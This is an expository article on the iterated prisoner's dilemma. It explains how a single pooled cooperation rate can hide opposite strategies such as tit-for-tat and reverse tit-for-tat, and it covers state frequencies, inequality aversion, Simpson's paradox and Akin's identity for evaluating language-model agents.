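# How a single cooperation rate can hide opposite responses to provocation and inequality

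## Cooperation rates, game states and policies

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. When an agent plays such a game over many rounds, its cooperation rate is the share of its moves that are cooperative. Evolutionary game theorists use this rate to compare strategies, and researchers who test language models use it to compare models.

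Suppose two agents each play a long game against a partner that cooperates in half the rounds. The first agent copies the partner's previous move. The second defects after the partner cooperates and cooperates after the partner defects. Both agents therefore have a cooperation rate of about 50 per cent.

An evaluator has good reason to distinguish the two agents. The copying agent rewards its partner for cooperating, while the other agent rewards defection, and anyone who plays against it long enough to notice can exploit it at will. The problem is worse if the evaluator wants to infer what objective a model has learned. A cooperation rate of 50 per cent fits both a model that returns harm for harm and one that rewards harm, though the two probably learned different objectives.

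### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard two-player social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These values are the most common in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024).

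Whatever the partner does, an agent earns more in that round by defecting. It gets 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Other payoffs produce the same conflict if they meet two conditions, which Akin (2015) sets out in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. First, the temptation to defect (here 5) must be the highest payoff, followed by the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the exploited cooperator's payoff (0). Second, twice the reward must exceed the temptation plus the exploited cooperator's payoff, so that two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other (here an average of 2.5 points a round) than by cooperating.

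When the game is repeated, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves and so induce cooperation later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. The two agents from the opening example illustrate this. If the copying agent starts by cooperating, a partner that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, while a partner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Against the agent that does the opposite, after the first round, a partner that always defects earns 5 points a round and a partner that always cooperates earns nothing.

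The case for cooperating also depends on whether the players know which round is last. In a round that both know to be the last, no later move can reward or punish what they do, so defection is the better choice. If each player expects the other to defect then, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Experimenters usually avoid this by not telling the players how many rounds there will be, as Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*.

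### States and policies

A state is the information the agent can condition its move on. In the simplest case, it consists of both players' last moves, which gives four states. The agent's move is written first, so CD means the agent cooperated and the partner defected.

| State | Agent's last move | Partner's last move | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
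| CD | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| DC | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| DD | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Each state gives the agent a different number of points, so some theorists label the states by payoff instead of by moves. Murase and Baek (2020) do this in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. The two notations contain the same information.

The order of the letters matters because a round that is CD for one player is DC for the other. The usual order puts the player's own move first. In that order, the copying agent cooperates after CC and DC and defects after CD and DD, so its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are (1,0,1,0). An analyst who puts the partner's move first will write the same behaviour as (1,1,0,0). A colleague who assumes the usual order will mistake this for the plan that Akin names Repeat, in which a player repeats its own last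 move whatever the partner did.

A policy gives the agent's probability of cooperating in each state. A policy that depends only on the last round is a memory-one strategy, and it is specified by five numbers. These are the probability of cooperating in the opening round and the four conditional probabilities P(C|CC), P(C|CD), P(C|DC) and P(C|DD). For example, P(C|CD) is the probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, use the same five numbers and the same order of letters.

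Some memory-one strategies, called reactive strategies, depend only on the partner's last move. A reactive strategy has P(C|CC) equal to P(C|DC), and P(C|CD) equal to P(C|DD), so two numbers describe it after the opening round. If those numbers can only be 0 or 1, there are four reactive strategies. Two are the agents from the opening example, one always cooperates, and one always defects.

Memory-one strategies leave out responses that depend on more than the previous round. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that an agent that looks back two rounds can face sixteen histories and needs sixteen conditional probabilities. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only if the partner has defected twice in a row. After CD, it cooperates or defects depending on the round before that, so its choice will look random to an analyst who looks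 back only one round.

For the same reason, four conditional probabilities taken from a log are not necessarily the agent's policy. Pal and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study that estimated such probabilities from games in which language models saw up to 20 rounds of history. They regard the estimates as cumulative statistics of behaviour, not as the conditional strategies the models were following. The estimates still show whether an agent tends to cooperate or defect after a defection, but they average over everything else the agent could see.

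### The pooled cooperation rate

The pooled cooperation rate is the share of all moves in the log that are cooperative, across every state, partner and round. The first letter of each state records the agent's own move, so the rate is also the share of rounds that ended in CC or CD. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculate it the second way in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

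A conditional cooperation probability uses only part of the log. To estimate P(C|CD), an analyst finds every round that ended in CD and calculates the fraction of the agent's next moves that were cooperative. If 10 of 40 such moves were cooperative, the estimate is 0.25. The pooled rate combines the moves after all four states with the opening moves, so states that occur more often count for more.

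The pooled rate is popular because evaluators only have to count moves to calculate it. Any game with a cooperative and an uncooperative move gives a rate between 0 and 1, which makes games look comparable, and evaluators can rank models using one number for each.

Pal and colleagues argue more broadly that most earlier studies of language models describe the outcomes of particular games and not the strategies that produced them. Someone who knows an agent's policy can work out how it would fare against a partner it has never met, which is not possible from the outcomes of its past games alone.

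### Named strategies

Game theorists have named several memory-one strategies, which are convenient reference points for describing an agent. The table gives the probability that each strategy cooperates after each state.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ignores the partner |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the partner |
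| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copies the partner's last move |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Does the opposite of the partner's last move |
| Grim trigger, memory-one form | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperates only after mutual cooperation |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | *q* | 1 | *q* | Copies the partner, but forgives a defection with probability *q* |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Keeps its move after 3 or 5 points, changes it after 0 or 1 |
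| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Defects once after being exploited, then cooperates again |

The copying agent from the opening example plays tit-for-tat, which won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. The contrary agent plays reverse tit-for-tat, which Baek and colleagues call Anti-Tit-for-Tat and describe as "somewhat paradoxical".

The value of *q* in generous tit-for-tat depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* sets *q* to the smaller of two quantities. With the payoffs used here, these are 1 − (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3 and (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so the strategy forgives one defection in three. Other writers only require *q* to be small and greater than zero.

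Forgiver comes from *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013), which studied a version of the game in which players take turns. Forgiver punishes a defection once, then tries to restore cooperation even if the partner has defected again in the meantime. It differs from win-stay lose-shift only in the entry for DC. After a successful exploitation, win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting, while Forgiver returns to cooperating.

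The policy (1,0,0,0) is only the memory-one form of grim trigger. Grim trigger is usually described as a rule about the whole history of the game, in which the player cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for good. An agent that remembers only one round cannot follow this rule directly, because the opponent's defection may have happened fifty rounds earlier. The memory-one form instead uses the agent's own last move as a reminder. Once the agent defects, its next state can only be DC or DD, and it defects again in both. The two versions produce the same play as long as nobody makes a mistake.

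The whole-history rule and the memory-one form act differently after a mistake. If the agent defects by accident against a partner that has always cooperated, it returns to cooperating under the whole-history rule, which responds only to the partner's defections. Under the memory-one form it is now in DC, so it defects and goes on defecting. If an agent that is punishing its partner cooperates by accident in a round when the partner also cooperates, the state becomes CC. The memory-one form then resumes cooperation, but the whole-history rule keeps defecting. This difference matters for language models because an experimenter may show them every earlier round, and such a model could be following either version.

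### Provocation and inequality

A provocation here is a defection by the partner in the round just played, which leaves the agent in CD or DD. The response to provocation is the agent's cooperation rate after the partner defected minus its cooperation rate after the partner cooperated. It is −1 for tit-for-tat, +1 for reverse tit-for-tat, and 0 for an agent that always cooperates or always defects.

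The subtraction is necessary because a player's cooperation after defection does not by itself show how it responds to its partner. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) measures forgivingness as the share of the partner's defections that a player answers with cooperation. By that measure, always cooperate and reverse tit-for-tat are both perfectly forgiving. Only a comparison with rounds in which the partner cooperated shows that always cooperate ignores the partner's moves, while reverse tit-for-tat defects after the partner cooperates.

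For some strategies, the response also depends on the agent's own last move. Win-stay lose-shift has a response of −1 if it last cooperated, because it cooperates after CC and defects after CD. Its response is +1 if it last defected, because it defects after DC and cooperates after DD. It would be a mistake to call such an agent retaliatory or forgiving without specifying its last move.

Inequality means that one player has more points than the other. The response to inequality is the agent's cooperation rate when it is ahead minus its cooperation rate when it is behind. A policy can be based on how the agent's score compares with its partner's. For example, *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) defines a competitive strategy as one whose user never gets a lower payoff than the other player.

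With the payoffs used here, CC and DD leave the gap between the players as it was. DC moves the agent 5 points up relative to the partner, and CD moves it 5 points down. The agent's lead is therefore 5 times the number of DC rounds minus the number of CD rounds:

lead = 5 × (number of DC rounds − number of CD rounds)

It follows that an agent is ahead exactly when it has cooperated less often than its partner.

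Being exploited produces provocation and inequality at once. In CD, the partner has just defected and the agent has just lost 5 points relative to the partner. An analyst who looks only at the last round cannot separate the two, because the agent is behind only after CD and ahead only after DC. Comparing "ahead" with "behind" therefore also compares a partner that cooperated with one that defected. Tit-for-tat would show a response to inequality of +1 by this measure, because it cooperates after DC and defects after CD, although its rule does not use points.

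An analyst can use the running total to separate provocation from inequality. An agent that has exploited its partner twice and then suffers one exploitation faces a provocation while still 5 points ahead. A round of mutual defection is also a provocation, and it leaves the gap unchanged. To use such cases, the analyst has to include the running total in the state alongside the last two moves. If the agent's cooperation changes with the total while the last moves stay the same, it is responding to something that no memory-one strategy can represent.

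## How averaging gives opposite policies the same cooperation rate

### The pooled rate as a weighted average

The pooled cooperation rate is a weighted average of the agent's conditional cooperation probabilities. The weight of each state is its state frequency, which is the share of the agent's decisions made in that state:

pooled rate = f(CC) × P(C|CC) + f(CD) × P(C|CD) + f(DC) × P(C|DC) + f(DD) × P(C|DD)

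Here f(CC) is the state frequency of CC, and the four frequencies add up to 1. An opening move has no earlier round before it, so an analyst either leaves it out or counts the opening as a fifth state. The equation is an instance of the law of total probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses to explain why a population's average depends on the mix of groups in it.

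For example, an agent makes 100 decisions, 40 of them after CC and 20 after each of the other three states. It cooperates 32 times after CC, 10 times after CD, 10 times after DC and 8 times after DD. Its conditional probabilities of cooperating are therefore 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and its pooled rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.6.

An evaluator who knows the rate and the four frequencies but not the policy has one equation with four unknowns, so many policies solve it. With these frequencies, an agent with probabilities (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5) also scores 0.6, and so does one with (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0.6). The first always cooperates after its partner exploits it, and the second never does.

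Opposite policies can also have the same cooperation rate when they involve no chance. If an experimenter asks for the same number of decisions in each of the four states, every such policy that cooperates in exactly two states has a rate of 0.5. There are six of these, including tit-for-tat, reverse tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift.

The rate puts some limits on the policy. A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the values it combines, so an agent with a rate of 0.6 must have cooperated at least 60 per cent of the time in some state and at most 60 per cent in some state. A rate of 0 or 1 fixes the agent's behaviour in every state that occurred. Close to those extremes, the limit for each state depends on how common that state was. An agent with a rate of 0.95 must have cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time in a state that made up a fifth of its decisions, but it may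 never have cooperated in a state that made up a twentieth of them.

The worked examples that follow hold the state frequencies fixed, although in most games they depend partly on the agent's own play.

### Averaging over the partner's last move

A retaliator and a reverse retaliator both use reactive strategies. The retaliator cooperates with probability 0.9 after its partner cooperates and 0.1 after its partner defects. For the reverse retaliator, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The strategies are noisy versions of tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat, with responses to provocation of −0.8 and +0.8, respectively.

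For a reactive strategy, the only frequency that matters is how often the partner defected. If the partner takes no notice of the agent's moves, that frequency is the same for both agents. With a partner that defects half the time, 100 decisions give these expected counts:

| Agent | Cooperative moves after 50 cooperations | Cooperative moves after 50 defections | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 45 | 5 | 0.50 |
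| Reverse retaliator | 5 | 45 | 0.50 |
| Coin-flipper | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

The coin-flipper ignores its partner and cooperates half the time, and it too scores 0.50.

A little algebra shows how much freedom the rate leaves in general. Let *r* be the pooled rate, *d* the share of rounds in which the partner defected, and δ the agent's response to provocation. Then

cooperation after the partner cooperated = *r* − *d* × δ

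cooperation after the partner defected = *r* + (1 − *d*) × δ

Subtracting the first line from the second gives δ, and averaging them with weights 1 − *d* and *d* gives *r*, because the terms containing δ cancel. The response to provocation can therefore take any value without changing the cooperation rate, as long as both probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

When *r* and *d* are both 0.5, δ can be anything from −1 to +1, so the rate doesn't show how the agent responds to defection. A high rate is more informative when the partner defects fairly often. If the agent cooperates 95 per cent of the time and the partner defects in a fifth of the rounds, δ must lie between −0.25 and about +0.06. If the partner defects in only a twentieth of the rounds, δ can be as low as −1. An agent that punishes every defection and otherwise cooperates would then cooperate 95 per cent of the time, and so would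 an agent that ignores its partner and defects at random one time in twenty.

### Averaging over partners and rounds

Evaluators often test a model against several partners and report one rate for all the games. Suppose one partner cooperates 20 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, and neither reacts to the agent. The retaliator's cooperation rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 against the first partner and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 against the second. The reverse retaliator's rate is 0.74 against the first and 0.26 against the second. If each agent makes the same number of decisions against each partner, both have a pooled rate of 0.50.

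| Agent | Partner cooperates 20% | Partner cooperates 80% | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Reverse retaliator | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Here the evaluator could recover the difference without seeing any states, by reporting a separate cooperation rate for each partner. If the agent's strategy is reactive, two rates give two equations in two unknowns. The retaliator's rate rises by 0.48 when the partner's rises by 0.60, so its response to provocation is −0.48/0.60 = −0.8. A rate against one partner is not enough, because an agent that ignored its partner and cooperated 26 per cent of the time would match the retaliator in the first column.

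The two agents have the same pooled rate only when they make equally many decisions with each partner. If the games against the less cooperative partner last 100 rounds and the others last 20, the retaliator's pooled rate is (26 + 14.8)/120 = 0.34, and the reverse retaliator's is 0.66. An evaluator who calculates a rate for each partner and averages the two will still get 0.50 for both agents. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, study the gap between these two kinds of average in the scores used to train and test language models. They show that the averages agree if every group has the same size or every group has the same rate. A published "average cooperation rate" can be of either kind, and when games differ in length, which one is used can affect whether two agents look alike.

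Averaging over rounds can hide how an agent responds to its partner, even when an analyst calculates separate cooperation rates for rounds after the partner cooperated and rounds after it defected. Suppose an agent usually copies its partner's previous move in rounds 1 to 5 and usually does the opposite in rounds 6 to 10, where round 1 is the first with a previous move to respond to. The partner defects half the time in both halves of the game. Over many games, the agent's cooperation rate after the partner cooperated is 0.9 in the early rounds and 0.1 in the late rounds, which averages 0.5. After the partner defected, the rate is 0.1 early and 0.9 late, which also averages 0.5.

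| Rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Response to provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent's measured response to provocation is zero, the same as the coin-flipper's, even though it reacted strongly to its partner in every round. The state left out the round number, so each conditional probability averaged over both halves of the game, and the opposite responses canceled. An analyst who adds to the state which half of the game each round is in will see both responses. Any other unrecorded variable could hide responses in the same way, so a measured response of zero means only that the agent's responses average to zero over the logged cases.

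### Cooperation when ahead and when behind

Averaging can also hide a response to inequality. Suppose one agent cooperates with probability 0.8 when it is ahead in points and 0.4 when it is behind, and another does the reverse. If each spends half its time in each position, both have a pooled cooperation rate of 0.6. Their responses to inequality, measured as the rate when ahead minus the rate when behind, are +0.4 and −0.4.

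The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to know what the agents had learned to value. Economists have a standard model of how people weigh their own payoff against the gap between themselves and others. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed it in 1999 to explain why people tend to share fairly in two-person bargaining but compete hard in markets. For two players, the utility of player *i* is

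U = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

The parameter α, sometimes called envy, is the penalty for each point the player is behind, and β, sometimes called guilt, is the penalty for each point it is ahead. At most one penalty applies at a time. A player with α and β both zero cares only about its own payoff.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. Someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They require α to be at least as large as β because an earlier experiment found that people dislike being behind more than being ahead, but they see no reason to put an upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar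 to make the other player lose 1.25 dollars.

The model's prediction in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on which payoffs the agent compares. Suppose it compares running totals and looks only one round ahead. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any lead is a multiple of 5 points, so a single round can close a gap but cannot reverse it. The table shows the agent's utility from cooperating minus its utility from defecting, so the agent cooperates when the number is positive.

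| Agent's position | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 5β − 2 | 5β − 1 |
| Level | 5β − 2 | −5α − 1 |
| Behind | −5α − 2 | −5α − 1 |

For example, when an agent is ahead of a cooperating partner, defecting earns it 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. But defecting also widens its lead by 5 points, which carries a penalty of 5β, so the agent cooperates if β is greater than 0.4. An agent that is behind always defects, because defecting earns more points and either keeps the gap from widening or narrows it.

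The model therefore predicts more cooperation when the agent is ahead, which matches the direction of the first agent's pattern (0.8 ahead and 0.4 behind) but not the rates. An agent that always maximised this utility would cooperate either always or never in a given situation, so a rate such as 0.8 requires some added randomness. Because α is at least as large as β, the case for defecting when behind is stronger than the case for cooperating when ahead. If equal gains and losses push the agent equally far from 50 per cent, an agent that cooperates 80 per cent of the time when ahead should therefore cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time when behind, whereas the first agent does so 40 per cent of the time.

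The second agent does not fit these assumptions. To cooperate more when behind than when ahead, an agent needs α + β to be negative, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. They say that some people probably have a negative β and enjoy being ahead, but such a person defects in both positions unless α is also negative. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows the weight on the payoff gap to be positive, for a model averse to inequality, or negative, for one that seeks it. Setting both α and β to −0.5 in the table above makes the agent defect when ahead and cooperate when behind, as the second agent tends to do.

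Typical human values of β are too low to make an agent cooperate unconditionally when it is ahead. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates α and β for language models from a bargaining game, cites Fehr and Schmidt for human values of about 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. With β = 0.25, the entries for an agent that is ahead are −0.75 and +0.25, so it cooperates only if it thinks the chance of a defection is above 75%.

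The predictions depend on what we assume the agent compares. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) applies the Fehr-Schmidt function to a single round, which corresponds to the "level" row of the table. An agent that starts afresh each round doesn't respond to the running total. If β is above 0.4, it does whatever it expects its partner to do.

The same work also analyses altruism, in which a player adds some fraction of the other's payoff to its own, and predicts the opposite. A player that values its partner's points half as much as its own defects if it expects cooperation, because defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. If it expects defection, it cooperates, because cooperating is worth 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With these payoffs, any fraction between 1/4 and 2/3 gives the same result.

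Suppose both players expect their partner to repeat its last move. The inequality-averse player (with β above 0.4, comparing payoffs round by round) plays tit-for-tat, and the moderately altruistic player plays reverse tit-for-tat. Against a partner that defects half the time, both have a pooled cooperation rate of 0.5, so the rate does not distinguish between their objectives.

Hashidate argues that equally altruistic players may cooperate at different rates because they hold different beliefs about what their partners will do.

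### Cancellation and Simpson's paradox

The retaliator cooperates more than the reverse retaliator after cooperation and less after defection. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the difference between the agents depends on the state. This example is not Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Here the groups share no trend for the pooled rates to hide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the paradox with causal interaction, since the paradox requires the relationship to reverse in all the groups.

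The statistician Edward Simpson's own example, from 1951, shows the contrast. A medical treatment and the control condition both have a success rate of 50 per cent (20 of 40 patients and 6 of 12). Yet the treatment does better among both men and women. Among men, it succeeds in 8 of 13 cases (about 62 per cent), against 4 of 7 (57 per cent) for the control. Among women, it succeeds in 12 of 27 cases (about 44 per cent), against 2 of 5 (40 per cent). The advantage disappears in the total because most of the treated patients are women, who recover less often, while most of the control patients are men.

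This result requires different weights. If men made up the same share of both conditions, the treatment would keep its advantage in the total. Similarly, when two agents have the same state frequencies, the difference between their pooled cooperation rates is a weighted average of the differences within the states. An agent that cooperates more in every state must then have the higher pooled rate, so a Simpson reversal cannot occur, although opposite responses can still cancel.

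A less cooperative model can have a higher cooperation rate if an evaluator tests the two models against different partners. Suppose model A cooperates with probability 0.95 after cooperation and 0.35 after defection, while model B cooperates with probability 0.85 and 0.25. A's probability of cooperating is 0.10 higher in both cases. If A's partners defect 80 per cent of the time and B's defect 20 per cent of the time, A scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.47 and B scores 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73. Both models' probability of cooperating falls by 0.60 after defection, so the reversal comes from the difference in partners, not from opposite responses cancelling out in the average.

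A reversal also requires some of B's conditional probabilities to be at least as high as some of A's. In this example, B's 0.85 after cooperation exceeds A's 0.35 after defection. If A's lowest probability were above B's highest, no choice of partners could put B ahead, because each model's pooled rate must lie between its own lowest and highest probabilities.

Formal definitions of the paradox differ on whether the overall rates can be equal. Blyth's 1972 definition requires an event to be less likely in one group than in another overall, but at least as likely in that group both when a further condition holds and when it does not. Here the event is cooperation, the groups are the decisions of models A and B, and the condition is that the partner has just cooperated. This definition excludes Simpson's own table, where the overall rates are equal. Mittal's 1991 definition allows equal overall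 rates and covers trends in either direction.

In *Simpson's Paradox*, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) compare these definitions by listing all 27 combinations of "greater", "equal" and "less" for two groups and their total. Their own definition requires a strict difference in the same direction in both groups, and a reversal or a tie in the total. The table applies three of the definitions to comparisons of cooperation rates.

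| Comparison | Within the two states | Pooled rates | Blyth | Mittal | Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator and reverse retaliator | Opposite differences | Equal | No | No | No |
| Model A and model B | A higher in both | A lower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As above, with partners that produce a tie | A higher in both | Equal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retaliator against two different partners | No difference | Different | Yes | Yes | No |

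The last row refers to the retaliator's rates of 0.26 and 0.74 in the earlier example. The retaliator followed the same policy with both partners, and the rates differed only because one partner defected more often than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this pattern Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the total but not within the groups. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay leave it out because neither group shows a trend that could be lost.

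None of the three definitions covers the cancellation in the first row. The amalgamation paradox, the broadest relative of the paradox, does not cover it either, because it requires the overall difference to be larger or smaller than the difference in every group. The retaliator and the reverse retaliator differ by +0.8 after cooperation and −0.8 after defection, and the pooled difference of zero lies between these values. The agent that changed its behaviour halfway through the game is the same kind of case, with rounds as the groups.

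"Simpson-type" is therefore accurate when one agent is more cooperative than another in every state but has an equal or lower pooled rate. When opposite responses average out, the correct term is "cancellation" or "interaction". The two problems need different remedies. Giving both models the same state frequencies prevents a Simpson reversal, but it doesn't distinguish the retaliator from the reverse retaliator, because their frequencies were already the same. The evaluator has to report their behaviour in each state to tell them apart.

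### Near-ties and sampling error

One objection is that these examples depend on carefully chosen numbers. The retaliator and the reverse retaliator have the same cooperation rate only if the partner defects exactly half the time. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay think exact equalities are unlikely in practice, although they say they have no formal proof.

The objection is correct about any particular pair of agents. With a partner that defects 20 per cent of the time, the retaliator's cooperation rate is 0.74 and the reverse retaliator's is 0.26. But the retaliator then has the same rate as some other agents whose response to provocation is positive. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.7 after cooperation and 0.9 after defection also has a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74. Its response to provocation is +0.2, while the retaliator's is −0.8. The algebra above implies that policies with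 positive responses and policies with negative responses can both produce any given rate strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the partner sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects.

Frequencies of one half can also arise easily in an experiment. They occur on average when a partner chooses at random with equal probability, and by design when the experimenter asks for the same number of decisions in every state.

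An evaluator can be misled even when the two rates differ, if the difference is within sampling error. If the partner's defection share is *d*, the retaliator's rate exceeds the reverse retaliator's by 1.6 × (0.5 − *d*). With 100 moves from each agent and rates near 0.5, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 for the difference, so the evaluator would treat any gap below about 0.14 as possible noise. The expected gap is smaller than that whenever the partner defects between about 41 and 59 per cent of the time.

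This calculation treats each move as an independent draw at the pooled rate. The two agents are more predictable than that once the partner's last move is known, so for a fixed sequence of partner moves, their sampling error gives a margin of about 0.08. The range of near-ties is then about 45 to 55 per cent. An evaluator who has only the pooled rates cannot make this correction, because it requires the conditional probabilities.

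Weaker responses make near-ties much more common. Suppose one agent cooperates with probability 0.6 after cooperation and 0.4 after defection, and another has these probabilities reversed. The gap between their pooled rates is 0.4 × (0.5 − *d*), where *d* is the partner's defection rate. At 100 moves each, the size of the gap stays below 0.14 when *d* is between about 15 and 85 per cent.

More data narrows these ranges. With 1,000 moves each, the usual margin falls to about 0.04, and the retaliator and the reverse retaliator are hard to separate only if the partner defects between about 47 and 53 per cent of the time. But collecting more moves is inefficient, because a short log already shows how differently the two agents respond to defection. If each faces ten defections, the retaliator will cooperate after about one of them and the reverse retaliator after about nine.

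## How an agent's own play decides which states it meets

If an agent's partner reacts to its moves, as most partners do, the agent's own play affects how often it meets each state. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat will face a defection in the next round, so its move helps determine the state it decides from afterwards. Two agents can therefore meet different states against the same partner.

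### The transition matrix

When both players use memory-one strategies, the current state determines the probability of each state in the next round. Let p1, p2, p3 and p4 be the agent's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, and let q1 to q4 be the partner's, with each player's own move listed first. After a round that is CD for the agent and DC for the partner, the agent cooperates with probability p2 and the partner with probability q3.

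The players choose at the same time, so the probability of each pair of moves is the product of their individual probabilities. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) arranges the sixteen products in a transition matrix, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p1 × q1 | p1 × (1 − q1) | (1 − p1) × q1 | (1 − p1) × (1 − q1) |
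| CD | p2 × q3 | p2 × (1 − q3) | (1 − p2) × q3 | (1 − p2) × (1 − q3) |
| DC | p3 × q2 | p3 × (1 − q2) | (1 − p3) × q2 | (1 − p3) × (1 − q2) |
| DD | p4 × q4 | p4 × (1 − q4) | (1 − p4) × q4 | (1 − p4) × (1 − q4) |

To find the probability of CC in the next round, an analyst multiplies the probability of each current state by its entry in the matrix's first column and adds the four results. The other columns give the probabilities of the other three states in the same way, and repeating the calculation gives the probabilities for every later round. Over a very long game, the average of these probabilities approaches the long-run state frequencies, which stay the same when multiplied by the matrix. If all eight cooperation probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, only one such set of frequencies exists, and the opening moves do not affect it.

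When the conditional probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, the opening moves can affect the whole game. Two tit-for-tat players who both start by cooperating always cooperate, and two who both start by defecting always defect. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they alternate between CD and DC for ever. So the same four conditional probabilities can give a cooperation rate of 1, 0 or 0.5. Akin shows that if either player sometimes repeats its own last move instead of copying the other's, the alternation eventually gives way to permanent cooperation or permanent defection.

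### Akin's identity

In the long run, the agent's cooperation rate and its policy must satisfy

f(CC) + f(CD) = f(CC) × p1 + f(CD) × p2 + f(DC) × p3 + f(DD) × p4

The left side is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated. The right side is the weighted average of its conditional probabilities.

The proof starts from the agent's probability of cooperating in any round after the first, which is the sum of the previous round's state probabilities, each multiplied by the matching entry in the policy. Averaged over *N* rounds, this sum becomes the right side, which is the agent's average cooperation in rounds 2 to *N* + 1. The left side is its average cooperation in rounds 1 to *N*. The two averages share every round except the first and the last, so they differ by at most 1/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows. The proof doesn't use the partner's rule, so the result holds for a partner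 with any memory and any strategy.

Akin credits the result and its proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. Hilbe and colleagues call it Akin's Lemma, according to *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015), and that name is still used. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) extends it to games with more than two moves.

Real logs are finite, and *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) gives a version of the identity that keeps the difference between the first and last rounds. With 100 rounds, that difference changes the rate by at most 0.01, but it matters more in short games. If a game continues after each round with probability 0.9, it lasts ten rounds on average, and the opening move is a tenth of all moves. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social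 dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) therefore keeps the opening probability in its form of the identity.

Moving terms across gives the identity a plainer meaning:

f(CC) × (1 − p1) + f(CD) × (1 − p2) = f(DC) × p3 + f(DD) × p4

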